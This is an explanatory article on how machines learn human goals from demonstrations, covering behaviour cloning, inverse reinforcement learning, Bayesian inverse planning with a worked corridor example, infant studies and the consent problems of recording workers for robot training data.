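# Learning goals from observed human behaviour, and carrying them into new settings

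## What it means to learn a goal by watching

Learning a goal from observation means working out, from a record of what a person did, what they were trying to achieve, so that a machine can pursue the same goal by its own means. The subject draws on robotics, machine learning and developmental psychology. Roboticists want to teach machines by demonstration instead of programming, and psychologists want to know how people, including infants, understand one another's goals. Goal learning differs from plain imitation because the learner acquires a goal instead of a way of moving, and may have to reach that goal by movements that nobody showed it.

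Suppose a person packs brown eggs into the carton on the left and white eggs into the carton on the right. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used this task to test whether a robot trained to pack eggs could learn to sort them from recordings of people. A machine that watches the person could learn the hand movements, such as reaching left for a brown egg. It could learn the rule, which is to keep the colours apart. Or it could learn the reason for the sorting, for example that a café has ordered brown eggs and the carton on the left carries the café's label.

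All of these machines do the same work while the cartons stay in place. If the cartons are swapped, the machine that learned the movements still reaches left with brown eggs and fills the wrong customer's carton. The machine that learned the rule still keeps the colours apart, but the rule doesn't specify which carton gets which colour, so the café may or may not get its order. The machine that learned the purpose follows the label. If the café then says that any eggs will do, the sorting no longer serves a purpose, and only this last machine has a reason to stop.

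The purpose is also the easiest of these to get wrong, because video shows it least directly. A machine might infer from the same video that brown eggs sell at a higher price, or that the packer just likes a tidy carton.

### Terms and notation

A demonstration is a recording of a person (the demonstrator) doing a task. A machine uses the recording as training data or as an instruction. Theorists usually describe demonstrations in terms of a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions.

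The state, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means where the eggs, the cartons and the hands are. The action, a, is what the person or machine does in that state. The dynamics, P, are the rules by which actions change the environment, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π, is a rule for acting, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A reward function, r, assigns a number, r(s, a), to how well action a in state s serves the goal. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. A real camera records images, not states, and working out the states from the images is a separate problem.

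The framework also applies to activities far from robotics. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) illustrate it with golf in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, and P represents the uncertainty about where the ball will land. Every shot costs 1, so a sensible player tries to take as few as possible.

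A goal, in its simplest form, is a state of the world that someone wants to bring about. Baker and colleagues turn such a goal into a reward function by giving each action a small penalty until the person reaches the goal. A reward function can also express things that a single end state cannot, such as how many broken eggs to accept in exchange for faster packing.

The reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal can be expressed as a reward function, is disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the assumptions that the field has left unexamined for too long. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Littman, Precup, Singh and colleagues, proves that some tasks have no Markov reward function that captures them. For example, suppose a packer may use either hand but must never switch, and the state records only how many eggs she has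 packed. A suitable reward function must give the highest possible total both to packing every egg with the left hand and to packing every egg with the right. But then neither hand can earn more than the other for any single egg, so a packer who switches earns the highest total too. Adding the hand she used last to the state solves the problem. The problem does not arise for packing eggs by colour or fetching a drink, and there "goal" and "reward function" can be used interchangeably.

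### Copying, inferring and planning

A machine can use the same recording in quite different ways. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy π to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current state. This requires no reward function r or transition model P, and the machine can use the trained policy to act immediately.

To infer a goal, the machine takes the recording and the dynamics P of the place where the person acted, and searches for the reward r under which those actions would have been a sensible plan. This r describes what the person was after, but to act on it the machine must plan, which means taking r and the dynamics of the place where the machine is now and finding a policy π that maximises expected total reward. The two sets of dynamics can differ. A machine that has stored r can therefore plan with the P of another room or another body, whereas a machine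 that has stored only π has behaviour fitted to the original room.

Another argument for learning the reward function is that it is often much more succinct than the best policy, especially in tasks that require planning (McGill University lecture slides, 2024). In egg sorting, for example, a policy has to cover every arrangement of eggs, cartons and hands, while the aim can be stated in a sentence.

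Copying is attractive because it needs no theory of why the person acted and no model of the environment. Inferring the person's goal needs both, and even then the problem is ill-posed, as Baker and colleagues stress, because a short stretch of behaviour is compatible with many goals. They compare it to vision, where the brain has to recover a three-dimensional scene from a flat image and can do so only with strong prior assumptions about what scenes are like.

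In practice, copying is the dominant method in robotics. Kareer and colleagues describe behaviour cloning as the typical way to train vision-language-action models, the networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Copying and goal learning are also harder to tell apart in a large network than in theory. A policy trained on enough different kitchens may act just as it would if it had a goal, even though it stores no r that an engineer could identify. Engineers can find out what such a policy will do in a new setting only by testing it in one.

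### A corridor with two drinks

The egg example is too complicated to calculate with, so we will use a much smaller one. A person stands in a corridor at position 0, with tea at position −3 and coffee at position +3. The person steps left or right, one position at a time, while a machine watches.

| Symbol | In the corridor |
| --- | --- |
| s | the person's position, a whole number from −3 to +3 |
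| a | a step to the left or a step to the right |
| P | each step moves the person one position in the chosen direction, without fail; a step against an end wall changes nothing |
| r | for a person who wants coffee, −1 for every step until +3 and nothing afterwards; for a person who wants tea, the same with −3 |
| π | the probability of stepping left and of stepping right at each position |

This is a one-dimensional version of the mazes that Baker and colleagues used. Their agents could move in eight directions or stay still, and the penalty for a move matched its distance, 1 for a straight move and √2 for a diagonal one.

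The corridor example is small, but it has the same difficulties as the egg table. Before the person takes a step, the machine can rely only on its prior assumptions about people and drinks. A person who takes two steps right and then turns back may have changed their mind, made a mistake, or wanted to walk a little before getting tea. The goals "go right" and "get coffee" also produce the same behaviour until somebody swaps the drinks.

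### How infants attribute goals

In the 1990s, Woodward ran an experiment on infants that was very close to the carton swap. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews it. Infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for and grasp one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. Infants as young as six months looked longer when the hand went to the old place and grasped the new toy than when it went to the new place and grasped the old toy. Researchers interpret longer looking as surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the hand to go to the same toy. Csibra cautions that this result ties the grasp to a toy but doesn't show that the infants saw the reach as a means of getting it.

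*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) comes closer to that. Infants watched an animation in which a ball jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the ball either jumped as before or went straight across. According to Csibra, whose account includes a follow-up with younger infants, nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the familiar jump, which no longer had a purpose. The pattern disappeared in a control condition where the obstacle had stood behind the ball from the start, so that the jump had never been necessary.

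From such results, Csibra and his colleagues proposed a scheme with three connected parts: the behaviour, the physical surroundings and the end state. In the notation above, these are the actions, the state with its dynamics, and the goal. The parts fit together when the behaviour is an efficient way to reach the end state in those surroundings, and an observer who knows two of them can infer the third. For example, a detour helps an observer infer the goal only if the observer can see the wall it goes around. Csibra also argues that the scheme works without any notion of desires or beliefs, which would let a program apply it without first having a theory of minds.

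Infants can also decide whether to copy at all. In earlier work that Csibra describes, fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head, and most of them later used their heads too. When the adult's hands were busy holding a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority did, apparently because the adult now had a reason for the odd method that the infants did not share. In Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), eighteen-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with an unfamiliar object. By Csibra's summary, the children then did what the adult had been attempting, though they had never seen it succeed. Twelve-month-olds do not manage this. Csibra suspects that the test is too demanding for them, because they have to set aside the ending they saw and replace it with one they inferred. When they watched an animation of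 an unfinished chase, which required no such substitution, twelve-month-olds did seem to work out the pursuer's goal.

The core of the psychological model, that agents pursue objects rather than places and take short paths to them, has held up better than its refinements. In the preregistered study *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds over video calls with simple animated shapes. The swapped-objects effect appeared again but was barely significant (p = 0.049, with 48 infants). The evidence that infants expect efficient paths was stronger (p = 0.008, with 47). The infants showed no reliable sign of treating a goal as specific to one agent, or of expecting an agent to turn to a different object when its favourite was out of reach.

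The animations came from a test for machines, which *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) had adapted from the infant studies. The neural networks of the time failed it. That result is several generations of models old and gives little evidence about present systems, but the test's design has lasted. An observer watches an agent act consistently, the scene changes, and researchers check whether the observer expects the same goal or the same movement.

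### Early machines that learned from watching

Robots were learning from human performance before anyone applied this psychology to them. In *Learning by watching*, Kuniyoshi, Inaba and Inoue (1994) built a system that watched a person assemble blocks. It divided the continuous performance into meaningful units and identified each operation in real time. It then analysed how the operations depended on each other and arranged them into a hierarchical plan. According to the paper, the system could carry out that plan in another workspace, from a different starting arrangement, to reach "an equivalent goal". So transfer to new settings was an aim from the beginning. However, the system worked with symbols and a model of the task domain that its designers supplied. It recovered only a plan, which does not specify what a robot should do when a step becomes pointless.

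Ikeuchi and Suehiro (1994), in *Task Recognition with Polyhedral Objects*, similarly aimed to build a system that would observe a human assembly task and generate the same sequence for a robot. They considered the Kuniyoshi group's hand-tracking work restricted because it relied on vision alone and used no geometric models of the objects.

The mathematical line is older, and the McGill University slides trace it to 1964, when Kalman posed the problem of inverse optimal control (given a way of steering a system, find the objective for which it is the best way) and solved it for systems with a single input. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) brought the question into Markov decision processes, where estimating a reward function from demonstrations is usually called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They had two uses in mind: teaching machines skilled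 behaviour, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. They also identified the field's central difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions all make the observed behaviour optimal. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that favours the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones.

Baker and colleagues wrote the infant scheme of environment, goal and action as a Markov decision process (MDP). They then inferred goals by inverse planning, which means finding the goal under which the observed actions would have been a sensible plan. They used Bayes' rule to combine how well each goal predicts the actions with how likely that goal was beforehand. They assumed that agents plan only approximately well, so a step that fits a goal poorly makes that goal less likely without ruling it out. In three experiments, they compared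 the model's inferences with the judgements of people who watched agents move through mazes, and they reported that the model accounted for those judgements quantitatively.

### The order of the work

Learning a goal from a person takes several steps. Someone has to record the person's behaviour, and the machine can start by copying it. To go beyond copying, the machine can compare a few candidate goals or estimate a whole reward function, and a person can narrow the possibilities by stating the task in words or as a program. Because people make mistakes and hold false beliefs, the machine also has to allow for actions that did not serve the person's goal. It then has to pursue the goal in an environment that works differently, or with a body that has grippers instead of hands. Before relying on the result, someone should test which goal the machine learned. The answer will often remain uncertain,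 so the machine also needs a way to act when it is unsure of the goal.

Each of these jobs raises the questions of whether the machine found the right goal and whether that goal holds elsewhere. A goal that is right in one setting may not hold in another, even if the machine has all the skill it needs. For example, a person who walks to the free coffee at the end of the corridor may not want coffee in a building where it costs ten pounds a cup.

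## Recording people and copying what they do

A machine that learns from a person needs a recording of what the person did, and most recordings leave something out. A video of someone packing eggs, for example, doesn't show how hard the person gripped them, or which command would make a robot's gripper do the same.

### What different recordings contain

Engineers get the most exact recordings from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer logs every command. The images and actions are the robot's own, so they don't need to be converted from a human body to a robot's. But each minute of data takes a minute of both a person's and a robot's time. *SALA* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for turning to video of people. The datasets for a single task are often small. For the real-robot tests in *Ego Guidance* (2026), researchers recorded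 between 57 and 220 teleoperated demonstrations per task.

Egocentric video is recorded with a camera that the person wears, so it needs no robot. The largest collection, Ego4D, has 3,670 hours of daily life from 931 wearers, according to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026). Software can estimate the hands' positions in three dimensions, which gives the learner approximate actions. These estimates are less accurate because the picture swings whenever the wearer's head turns, and because hands and held objects hide the points of contact. An ordinary camera also doesn't measure force. Picking up an egg and picking up a golf ball look much the same on video, but a robot that uses the golf-ball grip on an egg will break it. Human reviewers often go through the footage frame by frame to mark hand poses, grasp points and the timing of contact,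 according to The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried*.

Ordinary internet video is the most plentiful kind of recording, but it contains no record of actions. Screen recordings with clicks and keystrokes include the person's exact actions, and a program that later operates the same software can perform those actions because it can use the same mouse and keyboard inputs.

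| Recording | What the learner gets | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | exact robot commands, images from the robot's cameras | quantity; each hour occupies a robot and an operator |
| Egocentric video with hand tracking | approximate hand movements, the wearer's own view | forces, hidden contacts, robot commands |
| Ordinary internet video | large amounts of varied behaviour | all actions, and often a clear view |
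| Screen recording with clicks and keys | exact inputs and what was on the screen | whatever the person read, heard or decided away from the screen |

None of these recordings contains the goal. The most exact log of a packer's movements has no entry for the café's order.

### Filling in the missing actions

When a video lacks actions, a machine can often reconstruct them with an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts an action from what happened before and after it. This is easy in the corridor. If the person is at position 1 in one frame and position 2 in the next, they stepped right. Even a person who stays at +3 must have stepped right, into the wall. But if we also allow the person to stand still, two frames at +3 could result from either standing still or stepping into the wall, since neither visibly changes anything.

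Inferring an action from its outcome is easier than predicting what a person will do next. Prediction requires some idea of what the person wants, whereas the inverse dynamics model is given the outcome and only has to capture how the environment works. The corridor model, for example, doesn't need information about whether the person wants tea or coffee.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used this difference to train a system to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. They paid contractors to play while software logged their keypresses and mouse movements, then trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. On play held out from training, the model got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. The team also found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online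 and kept about 70,000, discarding clips with watermarks, a streamer's face or the wrong game mode. They used the model to label the remaining video with predicted actions and trained a policy on the result by behaviour cloning.

The labelled set was bigger than it needed to be. In a smaller test, gains levelled off once the inverse dynamics model had about 100 hours of labelled play. The researchers estimate that about $2,000 of contractor data was enough to make the unlabelled video usable.

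The cloned policy learned to chop down trees, make planks and occasionally build a crafting table, the workbench that a player needs for most later tools. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. After further training on recordings of contractors building houses, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before, and its first stone tools.

The most impressive result, making a diamond pickaxe, required a reward function as well as videos. The researchers wrote one that gave points for each item on the way to the pickaxe. They trained the policy by cloning on all the videos and then on clips from the early game, and improved it by reinforcement learning (trial and error, scored by a reward). The resulting policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Human players with the same objective did so in 12%, but the policy made iron pickaxes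 more often than they did, in over 80% of games compared with 57%. Reinforcement learning from a random starting policy earned almost no reward, because collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which random key presses almost never produce.

Engineers set the goal, and the 70,000 hours gave the machine habits that made it reachable. The cloned policy chose actions based only on what had happened so far in the game, so nobody could ask it for a particular item. Early experiments with video captions gave its designers only weak control.

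Baker, Akkaya and colleagues named computer use as another domain for the method. A company that controls the computers can log the inputs directly instead of guessing them, and Meta began doing this with its US staff in April 2026. iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, citing internal memos seen by Reuters, reports that the company's Model Capability Initiative logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work software and takes occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted examples of people doing tasks its models did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

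A robot that watches a human hand has a harder problem, because there is no keypress to recover. Many robotics researchers now use latent actions, which are codes that a network learns for describing the change between two images. In the usual construction, as Jin and colleagues describe it, an encoder takes an image oₜ and a later image oₜ₊ₖ and produces a code z. A decoder must then reconstruct oₜ₊ₖ from oₜ and a compressed version of z. Since the decoder already has the first image, the code only needs to carry what changed. A policy can then learn to predict z from oₜ alone, for both people and robots, without any recorded actions.

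The weakness is that the code may describe changes in the image that aren't part of the action, such as a lamp flickering or the camera turning. Codes from this kind of training also tend to cluster by scene, so the code for grasping a cup in a kitchen may be closer to the code for wiping the kitchen counter than to the code for a robot grasping a cup in a laboratory.

Jin and colleagues add two corrections. The first trains a second decoder to reconstruct the true actions in robot clips, recorded during teleoperation, from the code. The second pulls the code of each human clip towards the codes of robot clips with similar short descriptions, such as "grasp the cup". On four real-robot tasks, with the number of teleoperated demonstrations fixed, adding human video of the same tasks raised average success from 53.75% to 72.5%. This is good evidence that video without recorded actions can teach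 a robot something about a task, but weaker evidence about latent actions alone, since the method also relies on true robot actions and on language.

*Ego Guidance* learns from human video without reconstructing the person's actions. Two branches share one vision-language model. One branch predicts robot actions and learns only from robot data, while the other predicts what the camera will see next and also learns from human video. The human video can therefore affect the robot's behaviour only through the shared model. Adding unfiltered Ego4D clips gave worse results than robot data alone, but adding only clips with a steady camera and visible hands, about a quarter of the footage, gave better results. In simulated tests under changed conditions, success rose steadily as the researchers added up to 1,500 hours of video from another collection. On a real robot, the method completed 20 of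 50 trials, against 22 for π0.5, an established policy trained on much more robot data. That comparison can't show how much the human video contributed.

### Predicting the next action

Once a recording has actions, whether logged or guessed, behaviour cloning is easy to state. The training procedure looks for the policy that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable:

π̂ = the π that maximises Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

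where the sum runs over every step of every demonstration. In practice the policy receives camera images in place of s.

Suppose the machine has watched a coffee drinker at position 1 ten times, and the person stepped right nine times and left once by mistake. If p is the probability that the policy assigns to stepping right, position 1 contributes 9 log p + log(1 − p) to the sum. This term is largest at p = 0.9, so the clone steps left one time in ten, though the person wanted coffee all ten times. If the demonstrations never include position −2, any behaviour there fits the data equally well.

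This second gap lets small errors compound. A mistake takes the clone to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow and so is likely to make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in the worst case, a clone that makes mistakes with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits can have an expected number of extra mistakes that grows as fast as T²ε over T steps. The number would grow only as Tε if the clone could recover after each mistake.

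With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, T²ε is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, while Tε is 1. A bound of 100 mistakes in 100 steps guarantees nothing. We can get a more realistic figure by assuming that the clone errs 1% of the time while on the demonstrator's path, and at every step from its first mistake onwards. The expected number of mistakes by step 100 is then the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100, or about 37, compared with 1 for a clone that recovers.

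More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues used recordings of a person's laps to train a program to steer a kart around a floating track. The kart kept falling off however many laps they added. The laps were much alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. In a Super Mario game, a program they trained to copy a planning program often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them.

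### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with an ordinary clone, which acts while a computer records the states it reaches, including the bad ones. The demonstrator then says what they would have done in each state. The machine adds these pairs of states and actions to the dataset, trains again on all of it, and repeats the cycle.

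When a clone in the corridor wanders to −1, the demonstrator answers "step right", and the clone has an example to follow next time. The theory guarantees, roughly, that the extra cost grows as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. A wrong step in the corridor adds at most two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, so u is 2. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

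On the kart track, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, while an earlier iterative method still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, the best version of DAgger travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long, farther than the methods the researchers compared it with.

DAgger takes a lot of human attention, however. A person has to judge situations the machine got into, and the machine has to be allowed to get into them. That's fine for a kart in a video game but less so for a robot holding eggs. The person also keeps supplying knowledge of the goal one state at a time. A machine that had inferred that the goal was coffee could have worked out the step from −1 without being told.

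Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that theorists had made plain cloning look worse than it is. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic objective above, over whole runs instead of single steps. They show that, for a given number of demonstrations, the clone's shortfall grows in proportion to T, not T², if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, one policy serves for all time steps, and the set of policies the learner searches includes the demonstrator's. Without further assumptions, asking the demonstrator questions cannot improve on this result. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task after they put rewards on a common scale.

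The demonstrators in those two experiments were trained programs. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators vary, as people do, growth with T² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. They also accept that questioning the demonstrator probably helps in practice, for reasons that the standard assumptions are too coarse to capture. The T²ε bound therefore shows what can happen but doesn't predict what a particular robot will do.

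Robotics has mostly dealt with the problem in other ways. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a theoretical case for adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data contain recoveries from the start and nobody has to answer questions later. It also analyses action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions from one image and carries out some or all of them before using a new image. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), nearly every recent large robot policy uses chunking.

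A robot can do better by looking less often and carrying out a chunk of several actions from each image. Lazzati and colleagues tested the usual explanations for this on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A person's action was easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier, not the current one, which suggests that people act with a delay. On these tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an old image did at least as well as one that used chunks. In other settings, chunking had a further benefit because it combines predictions from images of different ages, much like averaging several models.

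The delay also affects how a learner infers goals. Suppose somebody swaps the coffee and the tea while a person is walking towards the coffee, and the person takes one more step before turning round. A learner that pairs each action with the current state would count that step as evidence that the person wants tea.

### When copying is enough

Copying works well when the machine will act in the same setting the data came from, there is a lot of data, and the demonstrator is good at the task. In that case, inferring why the person acted would not help and could introduce errors.

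Even then, it can fail at precise tasks. In the unperturbed robot trials of *Ego Guidance*, objects started within a square of 4 by 4 centimetres. Both policies moved a cucumber between plates in nine trials out of ten, but they loaded a toaster in only two, and one never hung up a cup. These were failures of skill that perfect knowledge of the goal would not have prevented.

When the researchers changed the scene slightly by putting a carrot next to the cucumber, the two policies also did worse, falling from nine successes in ten to four and five. A clone may also rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action, which researchers call causal confusion, or repeat movements that no longer work once the dynamics change. And when the demonstrator is clumsy, the formula rewards the clone for copying that clumsiness. A machine can correct a person's mistakes only if it has some estimate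 of what the person was trying to do.

### The people in the recordings

To meet the demand for recordings, some employers have ordinary workers wear cameras on the job, often without telling them that the footage will be used to train robots. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a woman who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, for $90 a month. Her employer had told her three times to wear a camera. She learned from NPR's reporter that the footage was meant to train robots to take over her job. A technician at a factory in Nagpur told The Indian Express, in *‘I’m working in my own grave’*, that he had to wear a camera on his forehead all day except at lunch and in the bathroom. His managers had told him the camera was there to "improve operations".

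The Guardian examined six factories in five Indian states, where workers received no separate pay for footage that technology firms later bought, according to Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers' heads*. Several companies said that factories were compensated and that permission went through management. None of the seven firms interviewed said it had asked workers directly. Agreement through an employer is poor evidence of consent when refusing could cost someone their job. Conditions vary, however, and Dar's *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* cites reports of 250 to 350 rupees an hour for some workers.

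Meta's office staff at least knew about the logging, but Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that they could not opt out at first. After weeks of protest and a petition with more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). In *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) thought Meta was unlikely to grant every exemption request.

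These workers have uneven legal protection. US employers can generally monitor staff if they give notice, as Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* explains. Valerio De Stefano, a legal scholar at York University, thinks the same practice would probably breach European data protection law, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. Notifying workers or getting their consent doesn't cover the other people in the data. A screen snapshot can include a customer's message, and a head camera films whoever stands at the next machine.

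Promises about use are also hard to keep. Meta said that safeguards protected sensitive content and that it would use the data only to train models. On 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta was suspending the programme after it had let the whole company see sensitive data. The next day, Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* that nobody knew how long the pause would last. Dagens reports that, in India, records reviewed by the news site Scroll.in show that some of the factory video also went into productivity reports that ranked workers and estimated their idle time.

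Surveillance of this kind can also spoil the data. At one garment factory near Delhi, Dagens reports, people talked more quietly once the cameras were on and became more conscious of pauses and mistakes. Such cameras partly record people's efforts to look busy. A clone will copy those efforts along with the sewing, and a machine that tries to infer the workers' goals will misread them unless it considers looking busy as a possible goal.

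## Finding which of several goals explains the actions

Most programs that infer goals by inverse planning follow the same steps as the model of Baker and colleagues. The machine lists the candidate goals and works out, for each, how a roughly sensible person would act. It multiplies the probability of the observed actions under each goal by the goal's prior probability, which says how likely the goal was before the person moved. It then normalises the results, which means rescaling them to add up to 1. In symbols:

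P(g | a) ∝ P(g) Π P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Here g is a candidate goal, a is the series of observed actions, and Π multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the rescaling comes later. P(g | a) is the posterior probability of the goal.

The probability of a single step comes from the behavioural model, the assumption about how goals produce actions. The usual choice is

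P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β · cost(s, a, g)),

where cost(s, a, g) is the cost of the cheapest route to g that begins with action a. The rationality parameter, β, says how reliably the person takes the cheaper option.

### The corridor, step by step

From position 0 in the corridor, the shortest route to the coffee at +3 takes three steps if it starts to the right and five if it starts to the left. This difference of two steps is the same at every position between the drinks. A coffee drinker therefore steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2β)). At β = 1, this probability is 0.881, compared with 0.119 for a tea drinker.

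| Steps seen (β = 1) | Coffee: prior × steps | Tea: prior × steps | Posterior for coffee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| right | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.881 |
| right, right | 0.388 | 0.007 | 0.982 |
| right, right, left | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.881 |

The same calculation is easier to do as a running total. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares two goals this way. For each action, it divides the action's probability under one goal by its probability under the other, then adds the logarithm of the result to the total. In the corridor, each step right adds 2β to the total for coffee over tea, and each step left subtracts 2β.

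So two steps right followed by two steps left bring the posterior back to 0.5. This is questionable because the formula treats every step as a separate choice with its own chance of error, and can't distinguish a change of plan from a couple of errors.

Some steps give no information about the goal. According to *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), an action is informative only in relation to what the person could have done instead. If somebody moves the tea to +2, tea drinkers and coffee drinkers are equally likely to take the first two steps to the right, so those steps don't change the posterior. Their actions differ only at +2, where the tea drinker stops. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls states where the goals lead to different actions "critical decision points".

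The conclusion also depends on the prior. The robot in that work starts with equal priors, which is convenient but not neutral. In the corridor, two steps right are 55 times as likely from a coffee drinker as from a tea drinker. Suppose a security camera records behaviour that is also 55 times as likely from a thief as from an ordinary visitor. With equal priors, the posterior probability that the visitor is a thief is 98%. If one visitor in 10,000 is a thief, the posterior probability is about 0.5%.

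### What β does

At β = 0, the model's person steps left or right at random whatever the goal, so the posterior stays equal to the prior. At β = 0.25, a person who wants coffee steps right 62% of the time, and two steps right raise the probability that the goal is coffee to only 0.731. At β = 3, a single step right raises it to 0.998. In the limit of infinite β, one step away from a goal rules it out.

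The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of cost. If every step cost 2 instead of 1, halving β would give the same predictions, so a β fitted to one task can't simply be reused in another.

A machine with the wrong β can identify the most likely goal correctly and still give it far too high a probability. Suppose people in the building behave as if β were 0.25, but the machine uses β = 1. Of the people who take two steps right, 27% want tea, but the machine's posterior for tea is below 2%. If it fetches coffee for all of them, it will be wrong about one time in four, while its posterior predicts an error about one time in 55.

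Engineers can estimate β from the behaviour of people whose goals they know. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that helps a user steer a cursor, with a goal model fitted to 1,968 cursor paths labelled with their true targets. The model penalises each input partly according to the angle between the user's push and the direct line to the target. However, no value of β describes a person who walks confidently to the wrong end after somebody has moved the coffee, because that person's mistake comes from a false belief, not a slip.

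### Planning no further ahead than the person

The corridor has only seven positions, so a reader can count the steps in each plan by hand. In a larger setting, computing P(a | s, g) requires the observer to solve a planning problem for each goal. The recogniser in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) computes two optimal plans per candidate goal, so twenty candidates take forty planning runs. The form of Bayesian IRL often used as a baseline computes a policy for each goal before the person has moved, which is infeasible in a task with 10³⁰ states.

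Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) reduces the computation needed to infer a goal by assuming that the person doesn't plan everything in advance. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model someone who searches for a plan until they have explored a limited number of states, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. The limit varies at random. The search is also noisy, so the person sometimes overlooks a better route.

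The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a plan for the next few steps. When it observes a new action, it lowers the weight of every hypothesis that predicted a different one. It plans further only for hypotheses whose plans have run out or do not cover the current situation. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* gives the example of a friend cooking. Once the friend has made dough, an observer can rule out everything but baked goods and look just a few steps ahead, perhaps to slicing apples or fetching pecans.

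The researchers compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL on four simulated tasks. Accuracy below is the share of problems in which the true goal had the highest posterior probability after three quarters of the actions.

| Task | Candidate goals | Accuracy, SIPS | Accuracy, Bayesian IRL | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, Bayesian IRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
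| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

SIPS was 15 to 180 times faster on three of the tasks and 16 times slower on Taxi, which has only 125 states. MIT CSAIL reports a speedup of 20 to 150 times and an accuracy of 75%, which is closest to the Doors, Keys & Gems result.

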